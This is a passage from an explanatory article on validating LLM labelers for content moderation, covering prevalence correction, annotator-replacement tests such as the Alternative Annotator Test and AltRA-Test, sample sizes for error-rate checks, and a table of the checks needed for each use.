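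Pinterest therefore normally reports the uncorrected figure and monitors the error rates. It applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between LLM and human results could be mistaken for a real trend. In the example, f is more than half of the measured prevalence. The items used to estimate f must also come from the same kind of sample, because a mistake on a popular post affects more views.

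According to Dobi and colleagues, most of the false positives are close to the policy line. That makes an inflated estimate less misleading about what users see. But if a platform removed posts based on these labels, users would still lose borderline posts that the policy permits.

### When an LLM can stand in for a human rater

Researchers without an expert gold set can still test whether an LLM is as good as one more human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a method for this. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether that person or the LLM agrees with more of the others. Ties count in favor of both. The researcher repeats this for each person.

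Suppose the LLM and one of the raters tie on 75 of 100 items, the rater does better on 15, and the LLM does better on 10. The LLM does at least as well on 85% of the items and the rater on 90%. The test subtracts an allowance from the rater's share because human labels cost more. With the 20-point allowance recommended for experts, the LLM wins this comparison. With the 10 points recommended for crowd workers, the LLM's lead isn't statistically significant. The LLM passes the test if it wins against at least half of the raters, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

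At least one of six older LLMs passed on nine of ten datasets, which covered tasks such as rating restaurant reviews and describing skin lesions. The test is clearer than an accuracy score alone because it shows how well people do on the same items.

However, it is poorly suited to rare, harmful errors. If 1% of posts break a rule, a labeler that never flags anything will tie with most people on nearly every post and pass. Calderon and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. But 100 random posts would contain only about one violation, which would then carry half the total weight.

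The basic version of the test also treats a missed death threat and a wrongly flagged joke as equally bad. It makes a larger allowance for the LLM when comparing it with experts, because experts are expensive. That makes sense for a research budget, but in a ban decision the user suffers from mistakes the platform accepted to save money. Like a majority-vote gold label, the test can favor an LLM that misses insults only a minority of annotators recognize. Calderon and colleagues suggest changing the weights for hate speech, but someone still has to choose them.

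*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for datasets in which different people labeled different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's and checks whether disagreement rises by more than a set limit, which is 10% by default. On one set of images with known correct labels, the test's result matched how the LLM's accuracy compared with people's in 44 of 45 cases.

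With each model's best prompt, LLMs passed in 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on a dataset of abuse directed at chatbots, but no model tested passed on Measuring Hate Speech. On that dataset, replacing one human label with Gemini's lowered agreement from 0.53 to 0.51. This drop was within the allowance, so Gemini might have passed with more than 300 items.

An LLM can also pass overall but fail with a particular demographic group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. When the test required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx raters. Neither test can detect mistakes that both the LLM and people make, so passing one doesn't replace an expert gold set.

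### How many posts to check

If a labeler wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, the chance that it wrongly flags none of 300 randomly chosen harmless posts is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A platform that finds no false flags in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that the labeler's false-flag rate is below 1%. For any other limit, the number of posts needed is about 3 divided by that limit, such as 3,000 posts for 0.1%. If the sample contains one false flag, the platform needs about 475 posts instead of 300 to show that the rate is below 1%.

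A good labeler can still fail this test. If its true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the 300 posts. The platform can avoid rejecting such labelers by using a larger sample and allowing a few errors.

Testing five groups in ten languages means testing 50 combinations, which takes 15,000 harmless posts for a 1% limit and 150,000 for a 0.1% limit. At a minute per post, the larger set would take one expert 2,500 hours. A labeler with a true error rate of 1% in every combination would still pass the 1% test by luck in about two or three of them. Keeping the chance of even one such pass to 5% takes about 690 posts per combination, or 34,500 in total. Where a platform can't collect enough posts, it should leave the decisions to people.

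Measuring how often an LLM misses violations requires a sample of posts that break the rule, and these can be hard to find. Estimating a miss rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points requires roughly 250 violations. If one post in a thousand breaks the rule, a random sample would need about 250,000 posts to contain that many. Oversampling posts that are more likely to break the rule, as Pinterest does, reduces the number that need to be reviewed.

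For removals and bans, it takes less work to check the flags directly. If 300 randomly chosen flags are all correct, the platform can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of flags are wrong, however common violations are. The platform can first run a trial in which it doesn't act on the flags, so that it can check them before they harm anyone.

### Matching the checks to the use

Every use needs a written policy, a fixed prompt and a fixed model version. The table lists the minimum additional requirements for each use. A check counts as evidence-based if a study has measured the problem that the check addresses or a platform has reported using the check. The evidence supports the individual checks, but it doesn't prove that the checks in any row are enough to make that use safe.

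| Use | Checks based on evidence | Checks based on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking classifiers | People label a random sample to see whether the LLM's errors favor any classifier | Repeat the check when a new kind of classifier joins |
| Research findings | Human labels from every group or period compared; a correction such as Threadsafe; model and prompt chosen in advance | An independent repeat before a platform changes its rules because of the finding |
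| Prevalence estimates | Probability sample of views; expert gold set; error rates measured on the same kind of sample | Correction once the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of measured prevalence |
| Ordering a review queue | Tests of the ranking for each group and language | Random checks of low-ranked posts; a maximum wait for serious cases |
| Hiding or removing a post | Expert gold set; separate error rates for each rule, group and language; random audits | The limits themselves; trial without action; switch-off rule; sign-off by the person responsible for the policy |
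| Banning an account | All the tests for removals, repeated on proposed bans; reviewers see the posts and the rule before the label | A person decides before the ban takes effect; the head of appeals also approves threshold changes |
| Referral to the police | All the tests for removals, repeated on proposed referrals; reviewers see the content before the label | A trained person examines the content and decides on every referral; a second person checks doubtful cases |
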